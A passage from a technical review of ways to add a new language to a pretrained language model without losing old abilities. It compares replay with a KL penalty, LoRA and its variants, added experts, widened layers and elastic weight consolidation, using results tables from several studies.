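*Forgetting in Language Models*, by Marek, Cho and colleagues, applies the method to a new language. They trained a model with 6 million parameters on English web text and then on Spanish, with the KL penalty on self-generated text. A version trained on 20 English tokens per parameter (about 120 million in total) learned Spanish without getting worse at English. Another, trained on 17,000 English tokens per parameter (about 100 billion in total), got worse at English whenever it improved at Spanish, and changing $\lambda$ only shifted the balance between the two.

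Marek and colleagues attribute the difference to spare capacity. They cite estimates that a model can store two to four bits per parameter, which is at most 3 megabytes for 6 million parameters. A model that has used up this space must overwrite old information to learn anything new. To test this, they trained small models on mixed English and Spanish from the start, and these couldn't reach a low loss in both languages either. No replay method could have fixed that, because those models were already trained on all the data.

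They then varied the length of the English training and the size of the model, and trained each model until it reached the same Spanish loss or had gone through the text 100 times. With a weak penalty, every model reached the target loss but forgot a lot of English. With a strong penalty, the small or heavily trained models never reached it. Liu and Niehues's finding that translation models forget more when the new dataset is large relative to the model fits this account.

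It's hard to tell how close a released model is to its limit. Llama 2 7B was trained on about 290 tokens per parameter, while Marek and colleagues put the most heavily trained small models at up to 60,000. This ratio is only a rough guide, since the researchers didn't measure how much information any model had stored. If a strong penalty keeps a model from learning the new language however long it trains, a larger model from the same family is worth trying. In a separate test on mathematics, though, adding the penalty reduced forgetting far more than using a larger model did.

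### Learning rate and training time

A lower learning rate also reduces forgetting, but it makes training slower. Marek and colleagues trained 6-million-parameter models to the same English loss, then trained them on Spanish at various rates until all had reached the same Spanish loss. Lower rates led to less forgetting, but below a certain rate, halving it doubled the number of steps without reducing forgetting further. Models that had learned English at a high rate also forgot less, but someone who starts from released weights can't change the rate used in the original training.

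With replay, the models could learn Spanish at a high rate and reach the target much sooner, with little forgetting. To save time in this comparison, Marek and colleagues mixed old and new passages in the same batch and used one next-token loss for both. Their other experiments used the separate penalty, usually with a quarter as much replay text as new text.

These runs suggest that more training steps might have recovered the learning that Han and colleagues' model lost at a lower rate. Their experiment kept the amount of training fixed, and the lower rate cut Qwen's forgetting but also reduced its learning of Korean by 15%. For a language with little text, more steps would mean repeating the same text more often.

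### Sampling from an instruct model

Instruct models learn to write answers and often can't write realistic user requests, so prompting one for replay text would require requests covering everything it can do. Marek and colleagues avoided this by giving Llama 3.2 1B Instruct only the start token, which led it to write the kind of text found in pretraining data. The first three samples began as a report on a medical trial, an article about Cinderella and a Python program.

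One study trained a model on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer chips, and measured forgetting on three English tests of science and general knowledge. Training on Verilog alone lowered these scores, but adding a KL penalty on the model's own samples prevented almost all of the loss.

In this experiment, the only one in the paper on a model with at least a billion parameters, the model learned a programming language. The experiments with human languages used models of at most 46 million parameters and protected only English. So the method works in principle for adding a language, but the paper doesn't show how well it would protect Spanish or Thai in a model the size of Llama 3.1 8B.

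### When substitute text makes forgetting worse

Marek and colleagues also ran the Verilog experiment with public text from Olmo 3's training data. With the KL penalty, this text worked as well as the model's own samples, but with the next-token loss, Llama forgot more than it did with no replay. They suggest that the next-token loss made the model learn the public text as another new subject, while the KL penalty only trained it to keep its predictions on that text unchanged.

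Yet mixing in public text with the ordinary next-token loss helped in the Basque and German experiments. The Basque result is easier to reconcile because Elhady and colleagues never tested the model's English. They think English makes the transition to the new language smoother, which could be true even if the model forgets some English.

*Replay on Demand* did measure old abilities, so its German results are harder to reconcile with the Verilog ones. One possible reason is that Qwen lost 10.8 points when trained on German alone, a loss large enough for even imperfect replay text to reduce, while the Verilog training was short and may have done less harm than the Olmo text. Llama was an instruct model, so training it to continue raw web text may also have weakened its tendency to answer questions.

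The weight of the replay text could also matter. In a test on a 205-million-parameter model, Marek and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 10, equivalent to a 91% replay share in the formula for mixing old and new text. The fixed share that worked well for German was 32%. If the Verilog run used a similarly high weight, the model would have learned a lot from Olmo's text. Nobody has tested these explanations against each other.

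The KL penalty avoids the problem, so it is the better choice for public text if the frozen copy fits in memory. A developer who can only use next-token loss should compare a short run with replay against one without it before starting the full run.

### Whether the samples cover every old language

Text that a model generates from only a start token should contain each language about as often as the training data did. German made up 0.17% of Llama 2's training text, so a developer would have to generate roughly 590 million tokens to get one million in German. The number quickly becomes impractical for rarer languages.

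Generating more text wouldn't raise German's 0.17% share of the penalty, because the penalty is an average over the samples. The model could still lose much of its German with little increase in the total loss. Some sampling settings may make this worse. Bansal and Sanghavi discarded the least likely tokens at each step, up to 5% of the total probability. If a cutoff like this applies to the first token, it could rule out every passage in a rare script.

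One remedy is to tell the model which language to write. Sun, Ho and Lee did something similar for tasks by giving each one its own generation token. With a single shared token, the oldest tasks gradually disappear from the generated samples. If each round of replay is 1% of the new data, the first task makes up about 1% of the text during training on the second task but only 0.01% during training on the third. Separate tokens kept the earlier tasks' shares equal. With a small amount of replay, this raised the average score after five very different language tasks, including question answering and sentiment analysis, from 69.6 to 71.5.

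Resta and Bacciu (2024), in *Self-generated Replay Memories for Continual Neural Machine Translation*, tried this with languages. They trained a translation model with 54 million parameters on one language pair after another. After each pair, the model used a tag for the target language to generate sentences, then translated them back to make replay pairs. This table shows BLEU scores after Arabic, French and Korean had each been paired with English, in that order, followed by training on Italian and Dutch:

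| Direction | No replay | Self-generated | Real examples | All pairs together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic to English | 0.0 | 16.5 | 26.5 | 31.0 |
| English to Arabic | 0.1 | 6.7 | 10.2 | 12.7 |
| French to English | 0.6 | 28.2 | 35.2 | 39.5 |
| English to French | 0.5 | 21.1 | 33.7 | 37.7 |
| Korean to English | 0.0 | 9.7 | 14.7 | 17.3 |
| English to Korean | 0.2 | 3.4 | 4.8 | 5.7 |

Replaying text the model had generated itself kept 53% to 71% of the score from training on all language pairs together. Replaying real examples kept 80% to 89%, with half as much stored text. In a larger experiment on United Nations documents, self-generated replay protected French-to-English translation much less well than Arabic-to-English, even though the model had learned French more recently. French to English scored 15.8 with self-generated text and 32.4 with real examples, while Arabic to English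 scored 29.1 and 39.8.

Naming the language helps, but retention is still uneven. These models were far smaller than modern language models, and each language pair in the table had about 460,000 training examples, so none of the languages was rare. Resta and Bacciu used ordinary next-token training on the samples, and a KL penalty might have closed some of the gap.

A released language model usually has no language tags, but a developer could start each passage with a few words in the language they want to preserve. But the samples will only be as good as the model's writing. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* points out that generated replay depends on the model's ability to produce what it knows. In *Polyglot Teachers* (2026), a study of six languages, models were less effective at generating training data for languages rarer on the web.

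If clean text exists in a rare language the model already knows, the developer can also apply the KL penalty directly to that text and choose how much weight the language gets. The Verilog experiment suggests that this would work even if the text isn't from the original training data, though it didn't test other languages.

### Learning from the model's own answers

The methods above sample text from the frozen model before training. *Can Generative Retrievers Learn Semantic IDs Without Forgetting How to Speak?* (2026) samples from the model during training and uses the frozen copy only to supply the correct predictions, so the penalty applies to text the model has started to write. The paper teaches a model codes for catalogue items, but the same technique could penalize a model that begins to answer Spanish questions in Swahili.

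On-policy self-distillation also uses the model's own answers to teach it the new material. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) use one model as both student and teacher. The student answers a question. The teacher, a slowly updated copy of the same model, is also given a worked solution in its prompt. Training moves the student's prediction for each token of its answer towards the teacher's.

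The teacher stays fairly close to the original model, which should limit forgetting. On a test of tool use, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct solved 42% of the problems alone and all of them as the teacher, with the solution in its prompt. The teacher's predictions differed from the original model's by 0.68 nats, compared with 1.26 for a model trained on the solutions in the ordinary way. Shenfeld and colleagues report that their method led to higher scores on new tasks and less forgetting than ordinary training, but used about 2.5 times the compute and four times the training time.

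*Disentangling Self-Distillation* (Zuin, Huet and colleagues, 2026) reports less favourable results from 1,200 training runs. For the same amount of learning, most versions of self-distillation preserved more old ability than ordinary training did. But on most tasks, models learned the most from ordinary training, which lowered their scores on general benchmarks by 3 to 21 points.

None of these tests added a language, and the method may not work well for that. The teacher can only help if the model understands the material in its prompt, and a few example sentences won't teach it Tibetan grammar. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, self-distillation did worse than ordinary training, which Shenfeld and colleagues attribute to the model's weak ability to learn from examples. They also found that the method works poorly when a model has to substantially change how it writes.

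*Crosslingual On-Policy Self-Distillation for Multilingual Reasoning* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests self-distillation on 17 African languages. The student gets a maths problem in, say, Yoruba, and the teacher also gets the English version and its solution. After training on 500 translated problems, the share of problems that Qwen 3 8B solved at least once in 12 attempts rose from 19.4% to 23.6% on average. The method helps the model apply mathematics it already knows in English to languages it partly understands, but it doesn't teach vocabulary or grammar from raw text.

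*Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the addition of a language. The study used reinforcement learning to teach Qwen 3 4B to translate between Tibetan and Chinese. The model first needed ordinary training on 5,000 examples to write usable Tibetan. The model then wrote eight candidate translations at a time, and training favoured those closest in meaning to a reference translation. The resulting model scored higher on a Chinese reading test than a model given ordinary training on all the data (47.0 against 41.8), but much lower on translation (BLEU of 0.45 against 0.60, on a scale from 0 to 1).

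The model trained with reinforcement learning forgot less Chinese than the one given ordinary training, but it also learned less Tibetan. When the task was writing Tibetan headlines instead, the two methods differed by less than a point on the Chinese test. The learning rate for reinforcement learning was one-fortieth of the rate for ordinary training, which could explain much of the difference in both learning and forgetting.

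## Freezing the model and training added weights

A developer can freeze the released weights and train only added ones, instead of using old text to restore the model's earlier behaviour. If the model does not use the added weights when it processes an old language, it handles that language exactly as before, and the developer needs no old data. This is hard to arrange in practice because most methods apply the added weights to every input.

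### Separate weights for each language

Translation researchers could arrange it, because a translation system knows which languages it is working with. Bérard (2021), in *Continual Learning in Multilingual NMT via Language-Specific Embeddings*, added Greek to a model with 80.2 million weights that translated between 20 languages. To translate from Greek, Bérard built a small Greek vocabulary, gave each token a new input vector, and trained only those 2.13 million weights on Greek text paired with English. A second version also trained adapters, which are small networks inserted after the layers of the frozen model. The table shows BLEU scores:

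| Model | Greek to English | Greek to 19 other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained on all languages, including Greek | 40.4 | 19.4 |
| New input vectors only | 38.9 | 18.8 |
| New input vectors and adapters | 41.0 | 0.6 |
| The same, plus 1,000 sentence pairs per other language | 40.9 | 18.2 |

Training only new input vectors worked almost as well as full retraining. Adapters improved translation into English but ruined translation into every other language. The model uses a code to mark the target language, and the Greek training data contained only the code for English, so the model soon lost the ability to use the other codes. Translation between the original 20 languages was unaffected because the system switches the adapters off for those languages, so freezing protects the model only when the added weights are off.

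Translating into Greek took more added weights than translating from it. With new vectors alone, English-to-Greek translation scored 25.7, compared with 32.5 for full retraining. Also training a Greek version of the last decoder layer and some adapters raised the score to 34.0. Bérard describes work by Üstün and co-authors that trained adapters without translated sentences, using text in one language at a time.

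The drawback is that the system must know the language of each request to load the right vocabulary and weights. That is easy when users pick the languages from a menu, but someone using a chat model might paste in a Swahili letter and ask in English for a Spanish summary. A language identifier could choose the weights for each request, but no choice suits this one, because the model needs the Swahili weights to read the letter and those weights can make its Spanish worse.

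### How LoRA changes a weight matrix

LoRA, the most common way to train added weights in a language model, usually avoids the need to identify the language by leaving them on all the time. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, write the changed matrix as

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

where $W_0$ is the original matrix, with $m$ rows and $n$ columns. $B$ has $m$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $n$ columns, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. Training changes only $A$ and $B$. Since $B$ starts at zero, the model is unchanged at first.

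The number $r$, called the rank, is small. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights. At rank 8, $B$ and $A$ have 4,096 × 8 weights each, for a total of 65,536, about 0.4% as many as the full matrix.

After training, the developer can merge the correction by adding it to $W_0$. The result is an ordinary model that runs as fast as the original, but the correction now applies to every language. For an input vector $x$, the matrix's output changes by $\frac{\alpha}{r}B(Ax)$. $A$ reduces the input to $r$ numbers, and $B$ turns those numbers into a change in the output. The output stays the same only if $Ax$ is zero or $B$ maps it to zero.

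Take a rank-1 correction on two-dimensional vectors, with $\alpha/r = 1$, $A = (1,\ 0.5)$ and $B = (0.2,\ -0.4)^\top$:

| Input | $Ax$ | Change in output |
|---|---|---|
| Swahili, (2, 0) | 2 | (0.4, −0.8) |
| Spanish, (1, 1) | 1.5 | (0.3, −0.6) |
| Spanish, (1, −2) | 0 | None |

Training a LoRA correction on Swahili improves the model's Swahili without checking how the correction changes its other languages. The correction's low rank limits how many directions it can use, but not how large it can grow. *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics* (Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard, 2024) analyses a simplified model in which forgetting depends on the size of the correction and the number of layers, and the transition between forgetting and not forgetting is fairly sharp. Storing the correction separately from the original weights doesn't help if it is applied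 to every request. Turning it off restores the original model exactly, but the developer then has to decide when to do so, as in Bérard's work.

Shuttleworth and colleagues traced much of LoRA's forgetting to what they call intruder dimensions. Any matrix can be split into pairs of input and output directions, each with a strength. Full training mostly makes small adjustments to the strongest existing pairs, while LoRA tends to add intruder dimensions, which are strong new pairs that resemble none of the originals. Shuttleworth and colleagues also found them in LoRA variants such as AdaLoRA, which *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Target Language Adaptation of LLMs via Source-Shielded Updates* (2025) uses as a baseline.

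To test whether intruders (new directions that training introduces into a weight matrix) cause forgetting, Shuttleworth and colleagues weakened the strongest one in each matrix. In a Llama 2 7B model trained on mathematics, cutting it to 30% of its strength removed a third of the forgetting and lowered mathematics accuracy by only 0.1%. Weakening original directions of similar strength increased forgetting. They didn't try this on a new language, but it is worth trying because a developer can find the intruders using only the weights from before and after training. The developer would still need some tests in the old languages to choose how far to weaken them.

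### LoRA in selected layers

Owodunni and Kumar tried to reduce LoRA's forgetting by using it in fewer layers. Their method, LayRA (layer-selective LoRA), trains rank-8 corrections in the first 10 and last 2 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, along with the input and output embeddings. They compared it with training the whole model, training only the first and last layers and the embeddings, and using plain LoRA in every layer. They trained each model for one pass over about 1.2 billion tokens of a single new language.

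The table gives accuracy on XNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, and on the commonsense test XCOPA. Guessing would score about 33% on XNLI and 50% on XCOPA. The columns for old languages average only the languages Meta lists as supported, six for XNLI and four for XCOPA.

| New language | Training | XNLI, new | XNLI, old | XCOPA, new | XCOPA, old |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
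| Swahili | None | 39.2 | 50.8 | 55.0 | 74.7 |
| | Full | 45.5 | 42.1 | 66.8 | 59.8 |
| | Selected layers | 46.7 | 45.5 | 66.0 | 63.5 |
| | LoRA | 47.7 | 48.8 | 66.2 | 69.3 |
| | LayRA | 45.3 | 49.0 | 64.6 | 68.9 |
| Urdu | None | 36.4 | 50.8 | 58.8 | 74.7 |
| | Full | 39.7 | 38.3 | 59.6 | 57.2 |
| | Selected layers | 42.5 | 39.9 | 57.6 | 60.9 |
| | LoRA | 42.7 | 46.0 | 59.4 | 72.0 |
| | LayRA | 41.0 | 47.4 | 61.0 | 73.4 |
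| Galician | None | 47.6 | 50.8 | 57.6 | 74.7 |
| | Full | 50.9 | 41.7 | 59.0 | 63.3 |
| | Selected layers | 53.8 | 44.4 | 58.0 | 67.0 |
| | LoRA | 54.0 | 48.6 | 62.2 | 70.3 |
| | LayRA | 54.0 | 49.7 | 63.2 | 70.4 |

With LoRA and LayRA, the model forgot much less than with full training and learned about as much, but it still lost a lot of accuracy in some languages. After Swahili training, Spanish accuracy on XCOPA fell from 81.4% to 70.6% with LoRA and 69.6% with LayRA. With LayRA, Italian accuracy fell from 72.6% to 60.2% after training on Galician, a related language, but only to 70.0% after training on Urdu.

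Owodunni and Kumar's results for Llama don't support their conclusion that LayRA forgets considerably less than plain LoRA. They compared the two methods 11 times, with three new languages on three tests and two on a fourth. On the supported languages, each method scored higher five times and they tied once, with LayRA ahead by an average of 0.2 points. LayRA also learned less of the new language in seven of the 11 comparisons. XCOPA has 500 questions per language other than English, so a single score has a standard error of about two points. Each result also seems to come from one training run.

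LayRA's biggest lead in the published averages comes from scores near chance. After Urdu training, it beat LoRA by 1.2 points on PAWS-X, a two-option test of whether sentences are paraphrases. That average includes Urdu, where LayRA scored 54.9% and LoRA 49.4%, and Swahili, where LayRA scored 53.5% and LoRA 48.0%. LoRA was a point ahead on the four supported languages.

Owodunni and Kumar repeated the Swahili and Urdu experiments with Qwen 2.5 7B. These are the Swahili results on XStoryCloze, which asks for the right ending to a story:

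| Training | Swahili | English, Spanish and Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.8 | 68.2 |
| Full | 66.6 | 62.6 |
| LoRA | 64.6 | 66.5 |
| LayRA | 62.8 | 66.6 |

LayRA again retained about as much as LoRA but learned less. It also learned less on XNLI, where Urdu accuracy rose from 34.7% to 45.1% with full training, 43.5% with LoRA and 40.4% with LayRA. Qwen learned much more Urdu than Llama did, probably because Qwen's vocabulary covers the Arabic script better.

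The evidence for the choice of layers is also weak. Owodunni and Kumar tried seven arrangements with Swahili, and training the last six layers instead of the last two gave a slightly higher average on all four tests. None of the seven trained only the middle layers, which would have been the most direct test of their idea that changing those layers causes forgetting.

LayRA's optimizer settings are worth checking before copying the method. Han and colleagues found that LoRA with a trainable output matrix can forget far more than LoRA alone, and LayRA trains that matrix. But Owodunni and Kumar trained LayRA with Adam's epsilon set to $10^{-5}$, a thousand times the usual value. If the gradients were as small as those Han and colleagues measured in Pythia 1.4B, the output rows of rare tokens would move by less than 0.5% of a full step. This may have accidentally protected LayRA from forgetting,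 and the same method with the default epsilon could forget much more.

### Whether LoRA forgets less or just learns less

Owodunni and Kumar list a single learning rate, $3 \times 10^{-4}$, for every method, which also weakens their comparison with full training. This rate is common for LoRA, but it is 30 to 60 times the rates some other researchers use to train a whole model on a new language. Much of the forgetting that Owodunni and Kumar attribute to full training could come from the high rate.

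The idea that LoRA reduces forgetting owes much to *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024). They trained Llama 2 7B on up to 20 billion tokens of Python code or mathematical web pages, after searching for the best learning rate for LoRA and for full training separately. On code, LoRA learned less and forgot less than full training, but on mathematics it learned much less and forgot about as much. Full training reached 29.3% on school maths problems and LoRA 20.3%, while both ended at about 61% on tests of older abilities. Biderman and colleagues concluded that LoRA can offer the better trade-off for code and full training the better one for mathematics.

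Two other groups made the comparison with new languages. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *SCALE*, trained Llama 3.2 1B on Korean web text without replay and chose learning rates that would make the methods learn similar amounts. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *MoE-LPR*, trained Qwen 1.5 1.8B on 24 billion tokens of Greek, Hungarian and Turkish, with a small amount of old text mixed in. In this table, each set of scores gives the original model, full training and LoRA, in that order:

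| Study and new text | Learning rate, full / LoRA | New ability | Old abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owodunni and Kumar, Swahili (XNLI) | $3 \times 10^{-4}$ / $3 \times 10^{-4}$ | 39.2 / 45.5 / 47.7 | 50.8 / 42.1 / 48.8 |
| Biderman and colleagues, code | Best for each | – / 26.3 / 22.4 | – / 54.5 / 61.7 |
| Lee and colleagues, Korean | $10^{-5}$ / $10^{-5}$ | 51.2 / 57.2 / 57.3 | 47.1 / 42.8 / 42.6 |
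| Zhou and colleagues, three languages | $5 \times 10^{-6}$ / $2 \times 10^{-4}$ | 34.4 / 41.1 / 33.0 | 54.0 / 49.7 / 44.4 |

Of the three language experiments, LoRA looks best in the one where full training used a very high learning rate, and worst in the one where LoRA's learning rate was 40 times that of full training. The two methods forgot the same amount of English when they learned the same amount of Korean. The studies also differ in LoRA rank and amount of training text, so learning rate may not fully explain the results.

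*Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) gives the clearest account of the disagreement. When each method uses the single learning rate at which it learns most, the paper reproduces Biderman and colleagues' finding that LoRA learns less and forgets less than full training. But full training can do the same at a lower learning rate. In the GPT-2 experiments, there was always a fully trained model that learned more and forgot less than LoRA. These runs used the same optimizer as pretraining, but a developer may not know which optimizer was used to pretrain a released model.

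Several other results also suggest that LoRA forgets about as much as full training. Liu and Niehues found this when they taught models to translate. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) used both methods to add new knowledge to Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The model learned almost exactly the same number of answers with each method on four tests. LoRA forgot slightly less than full training on two of the tests and slightly more on the other two.

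Shuttleworth and colleagues found that LoRA forgot less than full training even when it reached the same accuracy, although it forgot more at high learning rates. Elhady and colleagues' experiments with Basque are more relevant to adding a language. When they trained on Basque alone, LoRA kept most of the model's ability to learn from examples, which full training damaged. Full training with a tenth of the learning rate still preserved less than LoRA. Its Copain score rose only from 20.1% to 29.4%, compared with 39.6% for LoRA, and the model was left much worse at predicting Basque. But LoRA barely improved scores on the Basque tests, so the ability it preserved was of little use in the new language.

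A model can also show little forgetting because it learned the tasks poorly. In *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026), BERT, a small model, learned several tasks in turn. Average forgetting was 19.9% with full training and 0.6% with LoRA, but final accuracy was 64.5% and 59.5% respectively, so LoRA must have learned the tasks much less well to begin with. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained a similar model on six tasks, merging each LoRA correction into the weights before starting the next task. In that test, LoRA lost earlier tasks faster than full training did.

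Newer versions of LoRA don't clearly solve the problem. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) compares methods that train few weights, and plain LoRA had the lowest average forgetting in 9 of its 12 settings. In one of the other three, a high learning rate made plain LoRA forget the most. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) reports that plain LoRA caused a substantial drop in old abilities, and that a penalty on changes to important weights recovered about four points of that drop.

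LoRA seems mostly to balance learning and retention differently from full training, which often does as well with a well-chosen learning rate. Nobody has yet plotted the results of both methods over a range of learning rates for the same new language, which would settle the question. Until then, the best reasons to use LoRA are that it takes less memory to train and that the developer can switch off the weights it adds. A developer with enough memory for both methods should try short runs of each at two or three learning rates.

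### Added experts and a router

Zhou and colleagues' method lets the model choose between old and new weights for each token, so the user doesn't have to name the language. In each layer, they froze the original feed-forward network, the part that processes every token's vector separately, and added five trainable copies. These six networks are called experts. A small matrix called the router gives each expert a score for the current token. The layer runs the two highest-scoring experts and averages their outputs, weighted by score.

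Training has two stages:

1. Train the new experts and the router on the 24 billion tokens of new-language text, with no old text. An extra loss term encourages the router to spread tokens evenly over the experts.
2. Freeze everything except the router, and train it on a mixture of old-language and new-language text.

The second stage, called review, uses 50,000 documents each in English, Chinese and Spanish, or 138 million tokens in total. That is less than 1% as much text as the first stage uses. For every old-language token, the router gets a penalty of $-\log G_0$, where $G_0$ is the score it gives the original expert. The penalty is 0.69 if the score is 0.5 and 0.11 if it is 0.9.

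The table averages five tests in the three new languages and in the three old ones:

| Model | New languages | Old languages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 34.4 | 54.0 |
| Full training, with the same old text | 41.1 | 49.7 |
| Added experts, no review | 45.0 | 47.1 |
| Added experts, review without the penalty | 45.1 | 51.3 |
| Added experts, full review | 45.1 | 52.1 |

Before the review, the model had lost nearly seven points in the old languages even though none of its original weights had changed. The router had not been trained on those languages and sent many of their tokens to the new experts. Correcting the router recovered most of the loss without reducing performance in the new languages.

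The recovery is incomplete, partly because the layer always uses two experts. If the router gives the original expert 0.90 and a new expert 0.06, the original supplies 94% of the output (0.90/0.96) and the new expert supplies the rest. Small differences like this in every layer can change the final prediction.

The method therefore needs some text in the old languages, but not the original data; Zhou and colleagues used public collections. The router also seems to handle some languages that weren't in the review. The average score for French and Portuguese was 46.4 in the original model, 45.3 after the review and 42.5 after full training. Both languages are close to Spanish, though, so Thai or Japanese might not do as well.

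The finished model has 5.8 billion weights instead of 1.8 billion, and it uses 2.6 billion of them for each token. A version with one added expert has 2.6 billion weights in total and did nearly as well, averaging 44.1 in the new languages and 51.4 in the old ones. Starting the new experts as copies matters more than their number. When the five added experts started with random weights, the new-language average was only 38.4.

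### Making the model deeper or wider

A developer can also add whole layers. LLaMA Pro, a method by Wu and co-authors, inserts copies of existing layers between the frozen ones and trains only the copies. But each frozen layer receives different input than it did in pretraining, so the model can still forget. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, Qwen, which has 24 layers, scored 51.0 on the old languages with 12 layers added and 47.8 with 24 added, the latter below its score after full training.

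SCALE, the method Lee and colleagues propose, makes each layer wider instead. It adds new numbers $u$ to the end of each token's vector $x$ and enlarges the weight matrices to match:

$$\begin{bmatrix} W & W^{12} \\ W^{21} & W^{22} \end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} x \\ u \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} Wx + W^{12}u \\ W^{21}x + W^{22}u \end{bmatrix}$$

The original matrix $W$ stays frozen. If the developer also fixes $W^{12}$ at zero, the top half is always $Wx$, as in the original model. The new numbers then depend on the old ones but can't change them. Training $W^{12}$ in the upper layers lets each half affect the other, but risks more forgetting. A third version compares the predictions with and without $W^{12}$, and uses the one without it when they are similar.

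After training on Korean, the average scores were:

| Model | English | Korean |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3.2 1B | 47.1 | 51.2 |
| Full training | 42.8 | 57.2 |
| Added layers (LLaMA Pro) | 44.6 | 55.8 |
| Wider, $W^{12}$ fixed at zero | 46.1 | 53.1 |
| Wider, $W^{12}$ partly trained | 46.2 | 55.1 |
| Wider, choosing between paths | 46.5 | 55.5 |

The last version lost 0.7 points in English, compared with 4.4 for full training, and achieved about 70% of full training's gain in Korean. It used no old text and didn't need to know the language of the input. Even with $W^{12}$ at zero, English got slightly worse because the new numbers still contribute to the final score of every token. The Korean evidence is thin because it comes from three tests, and only one, a commonsense test called COPA, improved by more than five points under any method.

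### Enlarging the model before training all of it

Extra weights can also help without any freezing, if forgetting happens because a model has run out of room. Glocker, Kukk and colleagues (2025), in *Outgrowing the Curse of Multilinguality*, tested this by enlarging a model from 180 million to 572 million weights and then training all of them. Their technique, HyperCloning, doubles the length of each token's vector by repeating it and fills the larger matrix with half-strength copies of the original:

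$$\begin{bmatrix} W/2 & W/2 \\ W/2 & W/2 \end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} x \\ x \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} Wx \\ Wx \end{bmatrix}$$

The enlarged model therefore starts with the same predictions as the small one. Adding a little noise to one copy in each row and subtracting it from the other leaves the result unchanged, but lets the copies develop differently in training.

Glocker and colleagues trained models on 12 languages, separately and together. For most languages they also replayed up to 1% of the original English and 5% of the original code, but they used no replay for the three smallest. Enlarging the model generally helped it learn languages with plenty of text. Languages with little text gained more when the enlarged model first trained on additional English, probably because they didn't have enough text to make use of the added weights.

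Enlarging the model had a smaller effect on forgetting. With one new language at a time, a model enlarged just before the switch ended with almost the same average English score as the small model. With all 12 languages together, the enlarged model lost English more slowly and finished ahead on most measures, though every model forgot some English. This fits the idea that spare capacity matters most when there is a lot to learn. The enlarged model takes about three times as much memory to store. The original model knew only English and code, so the results don't show whether added capacity would protect Spanish or Thai in a model that already knew them.

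## Protecting selected weights while the rest are trained

Adding weights makes a model larger. To avoid this, a developer can train the existing weights while protecting the ones that the old languages depend on most. This requires estimating each weight's importance, then either freezing the important weights or limiting how much they change.

### Elastic weight consolidation

Kirkpatrick and colleagues call their method elastic weight consolidation (EWC). It adds a penalty to the loss on the new text:

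$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2$$

where $\theta_i$ is a weight's current value, $\theta_i^*$ is its original value, $F_i$ is its estimated importance and $\lambda$ sets the overall strength. The penalty works like a spring that pulls each weight back to its original value, with stiffer springs on more important weights. Suppose the new text pulls two weights equally, with a steady gradient of 0.1, and $\lambda$ is 1. Each weight stops where the spring balances the pull, at a distance of $0.1/F_i$. A weight with an importance of 10 moves by 0.01, and one with an importance of 0.1 moves by 1.

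The importance $F_i$ is a diagonal entry of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to each weight:

$$F_i = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(y|x)}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p(y|x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2\right]$$

For a language model, $x$ is a passage of old text and $y$ is a next token drawn from the original model's predictions. If a small change to a weight would greatly change the probabilities of likely tokens, the squared gradient is large and so is $F_i$.

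Kirkpatrick and colleagues derive the penalty from Bayes' rule. The probability of a set of weights, given both the old and new data, depends on how well the weights predict the new data and how probable they were given the old data alone. They approximate this second probability with a bell curve centred on the original weights, which is narrower for weights with more Fisher information. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that curve, apart from a constant. Using only the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix keeps the calculation feasible, but it treats every weight as independent, so the penalty also resists pairs of changes whose effects would have cancelled out.

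EWC needs text in the old languages to compute $F_i$, but only once, before training on the new ones. The text doesn't have to be the original data, and in principle the model could generate it. Whatever text the developer uses, the penalty is lowest at the original weights, so a poor substitute can make EWC protect the wrong weights but can't pull the model towards the substitute's style.

Calculating the Fisher information exactly is impractical for a language model because it needs a separate gradient for every token in the vocabulary at every position. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) compares the exact calculation with estimates that need less computation. One samples a single answer from the model's predictions, and another, the empirical Fisher, uses the correct answer from the data. Several popular code libraries add up the gradients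 of a batch before squaring them, so gradients of +1 and −1 cancel to zero even though both show that the weight matters.

On a series of image recognition tasks, average accuracy was 69.5% without EWC, 84.9% with the Fisher information calculated exactly, and between 83.3% and 83.8% with estimates that needed less computation. The exact calculation on only 500 examples per task gave 84.6%, so a small sample of old data was enough. On an easier series, all the estimates did equally well, but the best $\lambda$ differed by orders of magnitude between some of them. A developer who copies $\lambda$ from a paper therefore also needs to copy the paper's method of computing the Fisher information.

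### Adding Lithuanian to Gemma 2

Šliogeris, Daniušis and Nakvosas (2025), in *Full-Parameter Continual Pretraining of Gemma2*, used EWC to add Lithuanian to the 2-billion-parameter instruct version of Google's Gemma 2. They trained all the weights on a tenth of the Lithuanian text in CulturaX, a public web collection. Google hasn't released Gemma's original data, so the researchers computed the empirical Fisher on MMLU, a set of 15,908 questions across 57 subjects. This protects the weights that matter for answering academic questions in English.

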